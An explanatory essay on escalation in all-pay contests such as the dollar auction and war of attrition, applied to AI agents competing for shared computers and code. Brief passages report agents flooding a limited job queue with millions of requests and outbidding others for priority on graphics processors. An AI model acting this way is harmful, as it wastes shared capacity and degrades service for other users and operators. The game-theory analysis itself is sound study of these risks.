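# Escalation when AI agents compete for the same scarce resource

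## Contests in which the losers also pay

In most auctions only the winner pays, but in some contests the losers pay too, and a bidder can have a reason to keep raising after the price exceeds the value of the prize. Economists and biologists built the standard models of these contests to describe people, firms and animals. The models are now relevant to AI agents too, because agents increasingly share computers, queues and code, and there is often not enough for all of them. This raises the question of whether agents that want the same thing will spend more on it than it is worth.

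In an ordinary auction, only the winner pays. Suppose you and one rival are bidding in steps of 5 for a prize worth 100 points to each of you. The rival has just bid 100, and your last bid was 95. If you stop, you lose nothing. If you bid 105 and win, you lose 5. You therefore have no reason to raise, and bidding between people who know the prize's value ends at or near that value. If the loser also has to pay, stopping at 95 means you lose 95, and it is much less clear what you should do.

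Economists call a contest "all-pay" when every bidder pays something but only one wins the prize. The four versions relevant here differ in what bidders can see and how much the loser owes.

### The rules of four contests

*The Dollar Auction game*, by the economist Martin Shubik (1971), describes an auction for a one-dollar bill. Bids are open and rising. The highest bidder wins the dollar, and the two highest bidders both pay their last bids. Shubik and some colleagues played it at parties, and the economics blog Conversable Economist, in *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011), quotes the advice that a large crowd is desirable. Bidders below the top two pay nothing, so everybody pays only when there are just two bidders. A lawsuit over a strip of land can work much the same way where each side bears its own legal costs. One neighbour hires a surveyor, the other responds by hiring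 a better one, and whoever loses the case gets none of the money back.

The version with a 100-point prize and steps of 5 comes from *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026), an online experiment with pairs of bidders. Both players start at zero. Each click raises a player's bid to 5 points above the current highest bid, with no upper limit. Either player may bid at any time, even when ahead. Only the player behind may concede, and the round ends when they do or when they go ten seconds without bidding. Each player pays their own last bid, which makes this a two-player dollar auction. A player who wins at 60 gains 40 points, and one who loses at 55 loses 55. Ferraz and Houf call the game both a dynamic all-pay auction and a war of attrition.

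In a war of attrition, both sides pay for as long as the contest lasts, and whoever quits last wins. The biologist John Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, used it to analyse animal displays, meaning contests without physical contact that are won by the animal that continues longer. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) restate the assumptions that the two contestants value the prize equally and that the cost of competing rises with the length of the contest. A human example is two petrol stations at one crossroads, both selling below cost while each waits for the other to close. When one gives up, the losses stop for both. The survivor never pays for the extra months it was ready to hold out, whereas the winner of a dollar auction pays the whole of the winning bid.

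In a sealed all-pay auction, each bidder makes a single bid without seeing the others. The highest bid wins, and everyone pays what they bid. Architects in a design competition are in roughly this position if the firm that spends the most produces the best entry. Each firm draws up its plans at its own expense, and one firm gets the commission.

Everyone also pays in a lottery contest, or Tullock contest after the economist Gordon Tullock, but the biggest spender is only the most likely winner. Each contestant's chance of winning equals their share of total spending. In a raffle, for example, someone who buys 30 of the 50 tickets sold has a 60% chance of winning and pays for all 30 even if they lose.

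Now suppose one bidder goes to 60 and the other to 55. In the war of attrition, these figures are the most each is willing to lose before quitting.

| Contest | Who wins | Bidder at 60 pays | Bidder at 55 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary auction | The bidder at 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Dollar auction | The bidder at 60 | 60 | 55 |
| War of attrition | The bidder at 60 | 55 | 55 |
| Sealed all-pay auction | The bidder at 60 | 60 | 55 |
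| Lottery contest | The bidder at 60, with a chance of 52% | 60 | 55 |

The dollar auction and the sealed all-pay auction cost the bidders the same amount in this case, but only the dollar auction lets them escalate step by step. In the sealed auction, each bidder decides once and cannot respond to the others, though they may still bid too much. In the dollar auction and the war of attrition, bidders face the same choice repeatedly, each time with more money already gone.

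### Agents, and what they may contest

An agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps on its own. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that scientists from 13 countries helped to write, adds that an agent works with little or no human oversight, adapts along the way and acts on its environment, for instance by creating files or delegating tasks to other agents. An agent is now usually built around a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Developers add further software, called scaffolding, which according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) allows the model to plan ahead, pursue goals and interact with the world.

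The difference between a chatbot and an agent is a matter of degree. One criterion for agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of systems in use at the end of 2025, was that a system could reliably make at least three tool calls (requests to other software, such as running a program) from a general instruction, without step-by-step guidance. A program told to get an hour on a busy machine and then left alone to bid for it would plausibly meet this criterion.

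Computing time is the plainest example of a resource that AI agents may compete for. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) put coding agents with separate tasks and private deadlines on one shared machine, where the agents bid credits for turns. An agent cannot compile code or run a test outside its turn, and time in the queue counts against its deadline, so an agent at the back loses time even if it keeps its credits. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar contest over a limited supply of cheap hours on graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. An agent can pay a fee for a better place in the queue, and the agents it displaces may get slower service or service they cannot afford.

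In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic describes asking agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents sent requests up to 30 times a second. One run ended with 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,500 requests per accepted job. If the system chose among requests more or less at random, this was close to a lottery contest, because an agent improved its chances by sending a larger share of the requests, and every request used some capacity whether or not it succeeded.

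Agents can also contest a codebase, a program's source code, when their goals conflict. Sharing one need not lead to a contest. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini set 16 agents with a common goal to work on the same compiler. In another test, Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. Only one version could survive, but all three agents spent effort on theirs. This closely resembles a war of attrition, except that the agents could also interfere with one another's work.

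Some of these cases fit the models better than others. In a bidding game, the experimenter fixes the prize at 100 points, so anyone can check whether the bidding exceeded it. Nobody has put a figure on what it is worth to an agent, or to the person it works for, to have a program written in one language rather than another. Experiments on shared computers can therefore show wasted effort and damage, but they seldom allow an exact comparison between what the agents put in and what they stood to gain. Bidding games allow that comparison but leave out most of what makes the shared computer realistic, so answering the opening question requires both.

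### Three senses of going past the value

The claim that bidders "spent more than it was worth" can mean at least three things, any one of which can happen in a contest without the other two.

A bid above value is one bidder's bid that exceeds what the prize is worth to that bidder. In the petrol station example, suppose the local monopoly is worth 100 to each owner. One owner is ready to lose up to 120 before closing, which is a bid above value. The other closes after losing 10. Each owner has then paid 10, so together they have spent a fifth of what the prize is worth. It was not foolish for the first owner to stay open if the rival looked likely to give up soon.

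This separation is harder to find in a dollar auction, where each of the top two bidders pays their own last bid in full. Joint overspending means that all the bidders' payments together exceed the value of the prize. If both bidders value the prize at 100, a bid of 105 is enough to cause joint overspending, but it can also happen when neither bids above 100, so it is much more common than bidding above the prize's value. For example, an auction that closes at 60 against 55 brings in 115 points, even though the winner makes a profit of 40. With bids 5 points apart, joint overspending begins at a closing price of 55, when the two payments total 105.

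Joint overspending can happen even when both bidders use good judgement. Each raise on the way to 60 may have been worth making at the time. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries show in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* that even two perfect reasoners in a sealed all-pay auction will together spend more than the prize half the time, though not on average. Joint overspending is still the figure to watch for whoever owns the shared system, because it measures how much the contest wastes overall, but it is a poor guide to whether any one bidder made a mistake.

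A losing continuation is a raise made when quitting would have the better average payoff, counting only what is still to come. This can happen at very low prices. Suppose you have bid 5 and your rival, a program that never gives way when it is one step behind, has bid 10. You raise to 15, the program answers with 20, and you stop. You have lost 15 instead of 5, and the extra 10 points gained you nothing. The two payments total 35, far below the value of the prize. Ferraz and Houf built two bidding programs that behave this way. A person who answered each bid with one click and then waited could not win the round, because beating the program required raising again while already ahead, to put it two steps behind.

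### The choice at 100 against 95

A bidder can bid more than the prize is worth, and contribute to joint overspending, without ever making a losing decision to continue. In the example Ferraz and Houf use to explain their game, your rival has bid 100 and you have bid 95. You can concede or raise your bid to 105.

| What happens | Your result |
|---|---|
| You concede | −95 |
| You raise to 105 and the rival quits | 100 − 105 = −5 |
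| You raise to 105, the rival raises, and you quit | −105 |

The rival may answer a raise with a higher bid, but the usual account compares quitting only with raising and winning. In Conversable Economist's example, a bidder who quits loses 95 cents, while one who bids $1.05 and wins loses only 5 cents, so raising looks clearly better. If the rival bids again and the bidder then quits, the loss is $1.05. Ferraz and Houf write that continuing beats conceding for a bidder at 95 cents, which is right only if the rival is likely enough to quit.

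How likely is a matter of simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability that the rival quits after your raise. On average, raising then gives you

*p* × (−5) + (1 − *p*) × (−105) = −105 + 100*p*.

Conceding gives −95 for certain. If the rival gives up with probability *p*, raising is at least as good when −105 + 100*p* ≥ −95, that is, when *p* ≥ 0.10.

You can get the same result more directly by ignoring the 95. It is a sunk cost, which no later choice can recover, so it appears in every line of the table. The remaining choice is whether to add 10 points to your bid (5 to match the rival and 5 to move ahead) for a chance *p* at a prize of 100. The threshold for *p* is the addition divided by the prize, or 10/100.

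The threshold therefore does not depend on how high the price already is. When the rival has bid 20 and the bidder 15, conceding loses 15, raising and winning earns 75, and raising and losing costs 25, so the break-even probability is 0.10. When the bids are 500 and 495, conceding loses 495, raising and winning loses 405, and raising and losing costs 505, and the break-even probability is again 0.10. Every outcome in the second position is a heavy loss, but a bidder with good reason to think the rival will quit with a probability of one in five still does better by raising than by stopping, so a price above the value of the prize does not by itself show that the bidder is making a mistake.

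After your raise, the rival has bid 100 against your 105 and faces the same choice you did. Conceding would lose the rival 100, while bidding 110 and winning would lose only 10. If each of you thinks the other has at least a one-in-ten chance of folding, you both keep bidding, and every further raise adds 5 to the eventual loser's loss. If the rival quits at this point, you lose 5 and the rival loses 100. Both of you would have done better never to have bid, but that is a reason not to enter the contest and does not show that the last raise was wrong. Equilibrium theory addresses whether perfect reasoners would enter at all.

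The 10% figure assumes that you will stop if the raise fails. Sometimes a raise that cannot win immediately is still worth making because the next one may win. For example, if you know that the rival has only 110 points to spend, it will answer your 105 with 110, and your 115 will then end the contest. You will have lost 15 points, compared with 95 if you had conceded. The proper test compares everything you still expect to spend with everything you still expect to win, and the 10% rule is the special case in which the current raise is your last. The threshold also depends on how much you add to your bid. Against the programs that never fold when one step behind, you would have to go from 95 to 105 and then to 110 before the program replied. That adds 15 points, so the program would have to concede with a probability of at least 0.15 for this to be worthwhile.

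A raise by the bidder who is already ahead adds 5 points to that bidder's own bid without changing who leads. If the leader plans no further bids, the extra 5 points are worth paying only if they make the rival at least 5 percentage points more likely to quit.

The calculation also assumes that the bidder cares about average points and bears the losses. In Ferraz and Houf's experiment, the second assumption held only partly. Participants earned a bonus for a positive final balance but lost nothing for a negative one, so someone far below zero late in the session could raise on a much smaller chance than one in ten. An agent that spends its operator's credits may be in a similar position, unless the operator has given those credits value in the agent's instructions or training.

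Suppose an agent has bid 150 in a dollar auction for a prize worth 100. The record of bids is enough to establish a bid above value, and therefore joint overspending. Judging whether the last raise was a losing continuation also requires knowing how often rivals in that position quit. If one in five do, a raise of 10 points gained the agent 10 points on average compared with conceding, but if only one in fifty do, it lost 8. An agent that expects the first rate and meets the second has made no arithmetic error, but it will keep losing points on average with each raise until it revises its estimate of the rival.

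## The dollar auction between perfect reasoners

Game theorists usually assume that both bidders in the dollar auction are perfect reasoners. Each bidder cares only about their own average points, works out the consequences of every move, and knows that the rival does the same. The theorists then look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither bidder can gain by changing only their own. Whether these bidders escalate depends mainly on whether their budgets are limited and whether each knows the other's budget.

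### Why Shubik saw no solution

Two simple plans fail. If both bidders resolve to stay out, either one can gain by breaking the resolution, opening with 5 points and taking a prize worth 100. If a bidder enters with a plan to stop at 50, those 50 points are already spent when the bidding gets there, and another raise looks small compared with the prize. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, call this a time-inconsistency problem, in which the bidder makes a sensible plan at the start but no longer wants to follow it when the time comes.

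Theorists often deal with such problems by backward induction, working out what a player would do at the last move, then at the move before it, and so on back to the start. Shubik's auction has no last move, because nothing limits the bids, so backward induction cannot get started. He wrote that the game had "no neat game theoretic solution". Ødegaard and Zheng also read him as conjecturing that equilibrium play would bring in more than the prize is worth.

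*On the Rationality of Escalation* (2010) formally analyzes a dollar auction that can go on forever. If you know that your rival will quit at the next turn, one more raise wins you the prize, whatever the price. So "both bidders always stop" is not an equilibrium, although several earlier writers had said it was. The paper also shows that "one always bids and the other always stops" is an equilibrium, but this is little help to two bidders who have just met, since each would prefer to be the one who always bids.

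### O'Neill's solution on a small case

The dollar auction went unsolved for fifteen years. O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, solved it by limiting the bidders' budgets so that the auction had to end. In his version, two bidders have the same budget, and both know it. They take turns and may make jump bids, which are raises of more than the minimum step. They cannot make deals or threats. If raising and quitting would leave a bidder equally well off, the bidder quits.

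Measure everything in steps, so that the prize is worth *s* units and each bidder has *b* units to spend, with *b* larger than *s*. The first bidder should open with

((*b* − 1) mod (*s* − 1)) + 1

units, where "mod" means the remainder after division, and the rival should quit without bidding.

For example, suppose the prize is worth 4 units and each bidder has a budget of 6. The formula gives an opening bid of 3, which is one more than the remainder when 5 is divided by 3. Nobody will add more than 3 to their own bid in one turn, because adding 4 to win 4 is no better than quitting. The proof starts from the largest possible bid and works down.

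1. A bid of 6 wins, because the rival has no money to top it.
2. Suppose you are behind with a bid of 3 or 4, and your rival has not yet reached 6. You can jump to 6, which adds at most 3 to your bid and wins you 4. You do so.
3. Suppose instead that you are behind with a bid of 0, 1 or 2, and your rival has bid 3 or more. Reaching 6 would add at least 4, which is not worth it. If you went only to 4 or 5, your rival would jump to 6. You therefore quit.
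4. A bid of 3 thus beats anyone who has bid 2 or less. The first bidder opens with 3, the rival quits, and the first bidder makes a profit of 1.
5. A cheaper opening fails. If you open with 1 or 2, your rival jumps to 3, and you quit and lose your bid.

Nobody ever bids 6 in this auction, and the bid matters only because both players can see that someone who had already committed 3 units would make it. The same reasoning works for larger budgets. The winning bids are *s* − 1 units apart, counting down from the budget, and the formula gives the lowest one above zero.

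In the running example, the prize is worth 100 points (20 units of 5), and the winning bids are 95 points apart. With budgets of 250, the winning bids are 250, 155 and 60, so the first bidder opens at 60 and profits by 40. O'Neill's example has the same proportions. The prize is a dollar, bids are in nickels, each bidder has $2.50, and the opening bid is 60 cents. With budgets of 195 points, the winning bids are 195, 100 and 5, so the first bidder pays only 5.

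Small changes in the budget can have large effects. If each bidder has 190 points instead of 195, the opening bid is 95 and the profit falls from 95 to 5. The rule for ties matters less with a budget of 250. If indifferent bidders raised instead of quitting, the winning bids would be 100 points apart and the first bidder would open at 50. Real bidders seem unlikely to work out these figures unaided. The more durable result is that two perfect reasoners in this position do not bid against each other at all. O'Neill concluded that the auction is "not innately a trap" and that it exploits some irrationality in the bidders.

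### Unequal budgets and fixed steps

That conclusion depends on its premises, and the easiest to relax is that the bidders have equal budgets. *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction* (Waniek, Nieścieruk and colleagues, 2015) reports O'Neill's answer for bidders who know that one of them has more money. The first bidder opens with one unit if richer, or *s* − 1 units if poorer, and the rival then quits.

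| First bidder's budget | Rival's budget | Opening bid | First bidder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 60 | 40 |
| 195 | 195 | 5 | 95 |
| 190 | 190 | 95 | 5 |
| 255 | 250 | 5 | 95 |
| 250 | 255 | 95 | 5 |

The richer bidder can open at 5 because they can keep outbidding the rival until the rival's budget runs out. The poorer bidder can't do this, so they must open high enough to make entry pointless. After an opening bid of 95, a rival starting from zero would have to pay at least 100 for a prize worth 100. An extra 5 points in one bidder's budget changes who profits and by how much, but the auction still ends after one bid.

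Jump bids matter less than they seem to. *Jump Bidding and Budget Constraints in All-Pay Auctions and Wars of Attrition* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2006) compares auctions with and without jump bids and budget constraints. If bidders can raise only by a fixed amount and at least one budget is limited, the bidder with the larger budget wins at the smallest possible bid or for nothing. Near the end the poorer bidder cannot continue, so they should quit one turn earlier, and by the same reasoning the turn before that, back to the start.

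When bidders have equal budgets and raise by fixed steps, the outcome depends on which of them can make the last possible bid. If they alternate in steps of exactly 5 and each has 250 points, the last possible bid is the fiftieth, which belongs to the bidder who did not open. That bidder would always carry on to reach it, so opening loses 5 points and neither bidder wants to start. With 245 points each, the last possible bid is the forty-ninth, which belongs to the opener, who wins for 5. The bidders do not escalate in either case.

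Budgets matter even when they are well above the value of the prize, because bidders ignore the points they have already bid when deciding whether to continue. Dekel and colleagues illustrate this with two bidders. The first values the prize at 10.5 and has 20 to spend, while the second values it at 13.5 but has only 15. If the first opens with 6, the second will bid at most 13. The first can then jump to 16, which adds 10 for a prize worth 10.5 and exceeds the second's budget. The second bidder foresees this and quits, despite valuing the prize more.

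When budgets are unlimited, jump bids alone can prevent escalation if the bidders' values differ by at least one step. The bidder who values the prize more can always threaten a jump that the other would not match, so the other gives up at once. If the values are equal, as in the running example, Dekel and colleagues find that several equilibria remain. They credit the economist Wolfgang Leininger with publishing very similar results in 1991.

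Leininger (1989), in *Escalation and Cooperation in Conflict Situations*, first confirms O'Neill's answer that perfect reasoners should not bid against each other when bids come in fixed units. He then studies a more general game, which Ødegaard and Zheng describe as having no minimum raise. In this game, bidders can escalate in equilibrium. They start firmly, become more conciliatory, and end at a common level of commitment, which Leininger calls a "draw". With no minimum raise, bidders could keep topping each other while the price stayed below a limit. If the raises were 40, 20, 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, each half the last, the price would never pass 80. A minimum raise of 5 would end this series after the fourth raise.

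### Hidden budgets

O'Neill's bidders also need to know each other's budgets, and one wrong belief about them can lead to large losses. Suppose the first bidder has 195 points and the second has 250. The second knows both figures, but the first believes they both have 195. The first therefore expects a bid of 5, 100 or 195 to win.

The first bidder opens with 5. The second, who has more money and assumes the first knows it, bids 10 and expects the first to quit. The first instead jumps to 100, still confident that the second will quit. The second adds 95 to reach 105. The first adds 95 to reach 195, all the money they have, and the second adds 95 to reach 200.

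The auction ends there, with the bidders paying a total of 395 points for a prize worth 100. The loser is down 195 points and the winner is down 100. Yet each raise would have left the bidder at least 5 points better off than quitting if their beliefs had been right.

A better reasoner in the first seat would have become suspicious at 10, since a rival with only 195 points should have quit. A raise is evidence that the rival is strong. But if bidders always quit when a rival raised, weak rivals would have a reason to raise too, and a raise would no longer be good evidence of strength. Bidders may then have to spend a lot to find out who can last longer.

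In *Rational escalation*, Demange (1992) proves that when there is some uncertainty about the players' strength, the only stable equilibrium may involve escalation. She takes this as evidence that escalation is primarily a struggle to determine who is strongest. Her result considerably weakens O'Neill's diagnosis. Real bidders seldom know exactly what their rivals can spend, so their escalation could reflect missing information rather than the bad reasoning O'Neill would infer.

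### Spite

A bidder may also want the rival to lose. Waniek and colleagues give each player a spite coefficient α between 0 and 1. The player tries to maximise

(1 − α) × own profit − α × rival's profit.

When α = 0, the player is the ordinary bidder of O'Neill's theorem. When α = 1, the player cares only about making the rival lose, and Waniek and colleagues call this player malicious.

Suppose you and a rival each have a budget of 250, and you open at 60, expecting the rival to quit. A spiteful rival can jump to 155, after which you quit, because reaching 250 would cost you another 190. The rival has paid 155 for a prize worth 100, a loss of 55. You have lost 60 instead of gaining 40, so you are 100 points worse off. If the rival puts weight α on your losses and 1 − α on its own points, the jump is worthwhile when 100α is greater than 55(1 − α), or when α is above about 0.35. A bidder can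 therefore care more about their own points than about yours and still deliberately bid more than the prize is worth.

When α is above one half, the rival usually does better by getting you to bid more. For example, you open at 60 and the rival bids 65. Following O'Neill's strategy, you then jump to 155, which would win against an ordinary bidder. The rival bids 250 and ends the auction. You have lost 155 points, the rival has lost 150 after counting the prize, and together you have paid 405.

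A malicious bidder can do more damage with less money. If the malicious rival is richer than you, you open at 95, the rival bids 100, and you quit with a loss of 95. If you have 250 points and the rival has only 200, you keep bidding because you know you can eventually win. Waniek and colleagues show that the rival can then make you pay one unit more than its whole budget, which here is 205 points for a prize worth 100, a net loss of 105.

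These calculations assume that the ordinary bidder does not suspect the other's spite. *The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players* (Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2017) analyses auctions in which each bidder knows the other's spite coefficient. If both coefficients are at least one half, the auction still escalates, and with budgets of 250 the final bids are 250 and 150. If only one is that high, the less spiteful bidder usually stays out and the other wins for 5 points. Two mildly spiteful bidders usually stop after a single bid. Spite leads to heavy spending mainly when it is strong on both sides or when one bidder does not know about the other's spite.

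### No budget and steps of 5

If the bidders have no budgets, take turns, and can raise only to 5 points above the current highest bid, there is again no last move, so backward induction cannot start. But in one equilibrium, the bidder who is behind quits with probability 0.10 at every turn, whatever the price. This is a mixed strategy, which chooses actions at random with fixed probabilities. Ødegaard and Zheng (2022), in *Trilateral escalation in the dollar auction*, give the general rule that the bidder behind raises with probability 1 − 2δ/*v*, where δ is the step and *v* is the value of the prize. With a step of 5 and a prize of 100, that probability is 0.90.

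We can check that neither bidder gains by departing from this by working out what each position is worth from now on, ignoring the points already spent. Quitting when you are behind is worth 0. Leading is worth 10, because your rival quits with probability 0.10, which gives you the prize of 100, and otherwise you are behind again. Raising from behind adds 10 to your bid and gives you a lead worth 10, so it is also worth 0 on average. Since raising and quitting are worth the same, no other mixture of the two would do better, for you or your rival. 0.10 is also the break-even probability for the bidder at 95 facing 100.

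Perfect reasoners can now bid past the value of the prize. Once the bids stand at 5 and 10, reaching 105 takes 19 more raises, and the chance of that is 0.9 to the power of 19, or about 13.5%. The two bidders' combined spending first exceeds the prize at a closing price of 55. Reaching that price takes only nine more raises, and the chance of that is about 39%.

The average outcome is less extreme. From bids of 5 and 10, the bidders make nine more raises on average and pay a total of 105 points, 5 more than the prize is worth, because the opener's first 5 points are already spent. The average for the whole auction also depends on how often anyone answers the opening bid.

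In this family of equilibria, that probability can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.95. At 0, the opener wins for 5. Above 0.95, opening would not be worthwhile. The average total payment therefore ranges from 5 to 100, and the chance at the start of passing 100 is at most about 12.8%. Ødegaard and Zheng prove that no equilibrium of the auction brings in, on average, more than the prize is worth, so Shubik's conjecture was wrong. A single auction can still end far above the average.

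The bidders cannot tell from the rules which of these equilibria they are playing. Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that the escalation seen in experiments may be a failure of coordination between bidders who each reason well. One bidder may open at 5 expecting no reply, while another thinks a reply is worth trying. This is possible, but the theory allows anything from no contest to a long one, so it gives only weak predictions about whether a contest will start.

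The mixed strategy also has an awkward result when the bidders value the prize differently, because the one who wants it less is more likely to win once the contest is under way. Each bidder has to quit at a rate that keeps the other indifferent, so that rate depends on the other's value. If the prize is worth 100 to you and 50 to your rival, you quit with probability 0.20 at each turn and your rival with probability 0.10. The equilibrium is mathematically valid, but it is hard to believe that many people would arrive at it by thinking about their own interests.

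A third bidder makes more bidding patterns possible. In the version that Ødegaard and Zheng study, all three bidders pay their own highest bids, and the one in third place can leapfrog into the lead. In some equilibria, the third-place bidder keeps trying to do this until the gap to the leader becomes too large. Just before that point, the second-place bidder holds back and leaves the decision to the one in third. If the second-place bidder took the lead, the third would drop out for good, and the remaining two would start a contest in which the lead is worth no more than it costs. Once the top two have emerged, all three bidders do better on average in these equilibria than if the third had dropped out.

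The known limit on spending is the most important of O'Neill's premises for preventing escalation. Unequal budgets or fixed steps may change the winner and the price, but perfect reasoners who know the limits still do not fight. They may fight if they are unsure of each other's strength, if one fails to recognise the other's spite, or if there is no limit and bids rise in fixed steps. The last case can be tested by counting how often the price passes 100. If most two-bidder auctions with steps of 5 and no budget closed above 100, the 10% equilibrium could not explain the result.

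## Equilibrium in wars of attrition and other all-pay contests

Like the dollar auction without budgets, the war of attrition has no last move. But its winner stops paying as soon as the rival quits, so a player ready to go much further than the rival pays no more than one ready to go slightly further, and in equilibrium players are often ready to pay more than the prize is worth.

### The war of attrition with a known prize

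Each player needs a limit, the most they will spend before quitting. Suppose the prize is worth 100 points to both players and everyone's limit is 40. A player with a limit of 41 would win every contest after spending 40, for a gain of 60, so a shared limit of 40 cannot last. A very high shared limit also fails. If everyone stops at 80 and ties give each side an even chance, players win 50 on average but spend 80, so anyone who quits at once does better. Maynard Smith concluded that no fixed limit is stable and that limits must vary unpredictably.

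To see how they must vary, apply the break-even rule from the dollar auction, in which the added cost divided by the prize gives the chance of success that a bidder needs. Holding on for one more point is worthwhile if the chance that your rival quits in the meantime is above 1 in 100. You are willing either to stay or to go only when it is exactly 1 in 100. In equilibrium, each player therefore quits at a constant rate of 1/*V* per point of cost, where *V* is the value of the prize, however much they have already paid. In very small steps, the chance that a player has quit by cost *x* is

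1 − exp(−*x*/*V*),

where exp(−*x*/*V*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power −*x*/*V*.

With *V* = 100, each player is prepared to go past 100 with probability exp(−1), or 37%. The contest gets that far only if both are, which happens with probability 13.5%, so even the winner ends up with a loss in about one contest in seven. Half of contests end before either side's cost reaches 35. Each player's cost averages 50, so the expected total cost equals the whole prize. Each player also wins the 100 half the time, so their expected net gain is zero, the same as from quitting at once.

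Maynard Smith admitted that this looks odd, since animals that fought over food in this way would use up all the energy they won. He answered that *V* measures only the winner's advantage over the loser. A bird that loses a territory may still breed in a poorer one, so the prize is the difference in value between the two territories. Similarly, if a computing job that loses its turn can run an hour later, the prize is the value of running an hour sooner, not the value of the whole job.

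He also had to check that the population would keep this strategy once it had adopted it. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that a rare mutant cannot displace. A mutant with a fixed limit *m* earns zero on average against the mixed population, just as everyone else does, so the test is what happens when players meet the mutant. There the mixed strategy earns more than the mutant earns against its own kind, by

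2*V* exp(−*m*/*V*) − 3*V*/2 + *m*.

For a prize of 100, this is at least 19 points whatever limit the mutant has.

In *Chris Cannings*, a review of the mathematician's work, his former students Bishop, Broom and Southwell (2019) recall that Maynard Smith had no doubt about the answer but told Cannings the proof was incomplete. Bishop and Cannings gave the full solution in 1978. They then let the prize and the running cost change during the contest, and found that under reasonable assumptions such a contest has at most one evolutionarily stable strategy.

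Bishop and colleagues also give a formula, due to Haigh and Cannings, for contests in which more than two players fix their limits at the start. With three players and one prize, each player has about a 20% chance of being prepared to go past 100, compared with 37% with two. The average total cost is still 100, because each player still breaks even on average.

Maynard Smith argued that players should also keep their limits secret. If you truthfully reveal that you will stop at 60, your rival can keep going until you quit. If players can lie, they will all claim they will never stop, so no one will have reason to believe them. He found some support in a study of Siamese fighting fish, whose contests varied greatly in length. The eventual winner and loser displayed in much the same way until near the end.

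### The same prize under other rules

In a sealed all-pay auction for a prize worth 100 points, nobody should bid more than 100, because a bid of 105 loses at least 5 points and a bid of zero loses nothing. In equilibrium, both players choose a bid at random from 0 to 100, with every amount equally likely. A bid of 30 then wins 30% of the time, so it returns 30 points on average, the same as the bid. Every other bid up to 100 also breaks even, so neither player can gain by changing. The average bid is 50 and the average total is 100, as in the war of attrition. With more than two bidders, *The all-pay-auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) shows that there is also a continuum of equilibria in which bidders with equal values behave differently.

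The lottery contest is less wasteful, because outspending your rival improves your chances without settling the matter. If you spend *x* and your rival spends *y*, your average profit is

100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

In equilibrium, you and your rival each spend 25 points and make an average profit of 25. Raising your spending to 30 would increase your chance of winning from 50% to about 54.5%, adding about 4.5 points to your expected prize but costing you 5. Cutting it to 20 would save you 5 points but reduce your expected prize by about 5.6. Spending more than 25 is never your best choice, whatever you expect your rival to spend.

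| With two players and a prize of 100 | War of attrition | Sealed all-pay auction | Lottery contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium plan | Random limit, averaging 100 | Random bid from 0 to 100 | Spend 25 |
| Chance that a given player is prepared to pass 100 | 37% | 0 | 0 |
| Average payment by each player | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Average total payment | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Chance of joint overspending | 37% | 50% | 0 |
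| Average profit for each player | 0 | 0 | 25 |

If an agent is willing to spend 120 on this prize, whether that is a mistake depends on the contest. In the war of attrition, about 30% of perfect reasoners would go at least that far. In the sealed auction, a bid of 120 is a mistake whatever the rival does, and in the lottery contest even a bid of 30 is. An experimenter who counts every bid above 100 as an error will therefore classify those bids correctly in the sealed auction, but will mislabel rational play in the war of attrition and miss all the errors between 25 and 100 in the lottery contest.

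Another complication in the war of attrition is that the winner's limit usually stays hidden. If one player quits at 30, nobody learns whether the other would have stopped at 35 or at 300. It is therefore natural to measure the share of contests that last beyond 100, which should be 13.5% in equilibrium. Any single limit is consistent with equilibrium, so it takes many contests to show that players persist longer than equilibrium predicts.

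### Why one side might concede at once

In the mixed equilibrium, both players use the same strategy, but in other equilibria they behave very differently. Suppose you are sure that your rival will hold out past 100. Your best choice is to quit immediately, and because you do, your rival loses no points by being willing to fight. This is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse, in which your rival quits immediately. Neither player wastes any points in either equilibrium.

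*The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) shows that there is also a range of equilibria in between, in which one player quits at once with some probability and, if that player doesn't quit, both carry on as in the mixed equilibrium. If you quit at once 40% of the time, the average total cost falls from 100 to 60, and your rival gets the whole saving. The two players cannot both do this, because each would gain by waiting a moment to see whether the other quit.

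The rules do not determine who should quit, so players need something else to go on, such as a difference in how much they value the prize. But in the mixed equilibrium, as in the dollar auction, the player who values the prize more quits faster. If the prize is worth 100 to you and 50 to your rival, you quit at twice your rival's rate, although one would expect the rival to leave. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls this "quirky" and notes that earlier theorists thought the weaker player should concede immediately. There is also a technical reason to distrust the mixed equilibrium. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2022), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, find that it disappears when the players' running payoffs vary at random and they would receive different amounts on leaving.

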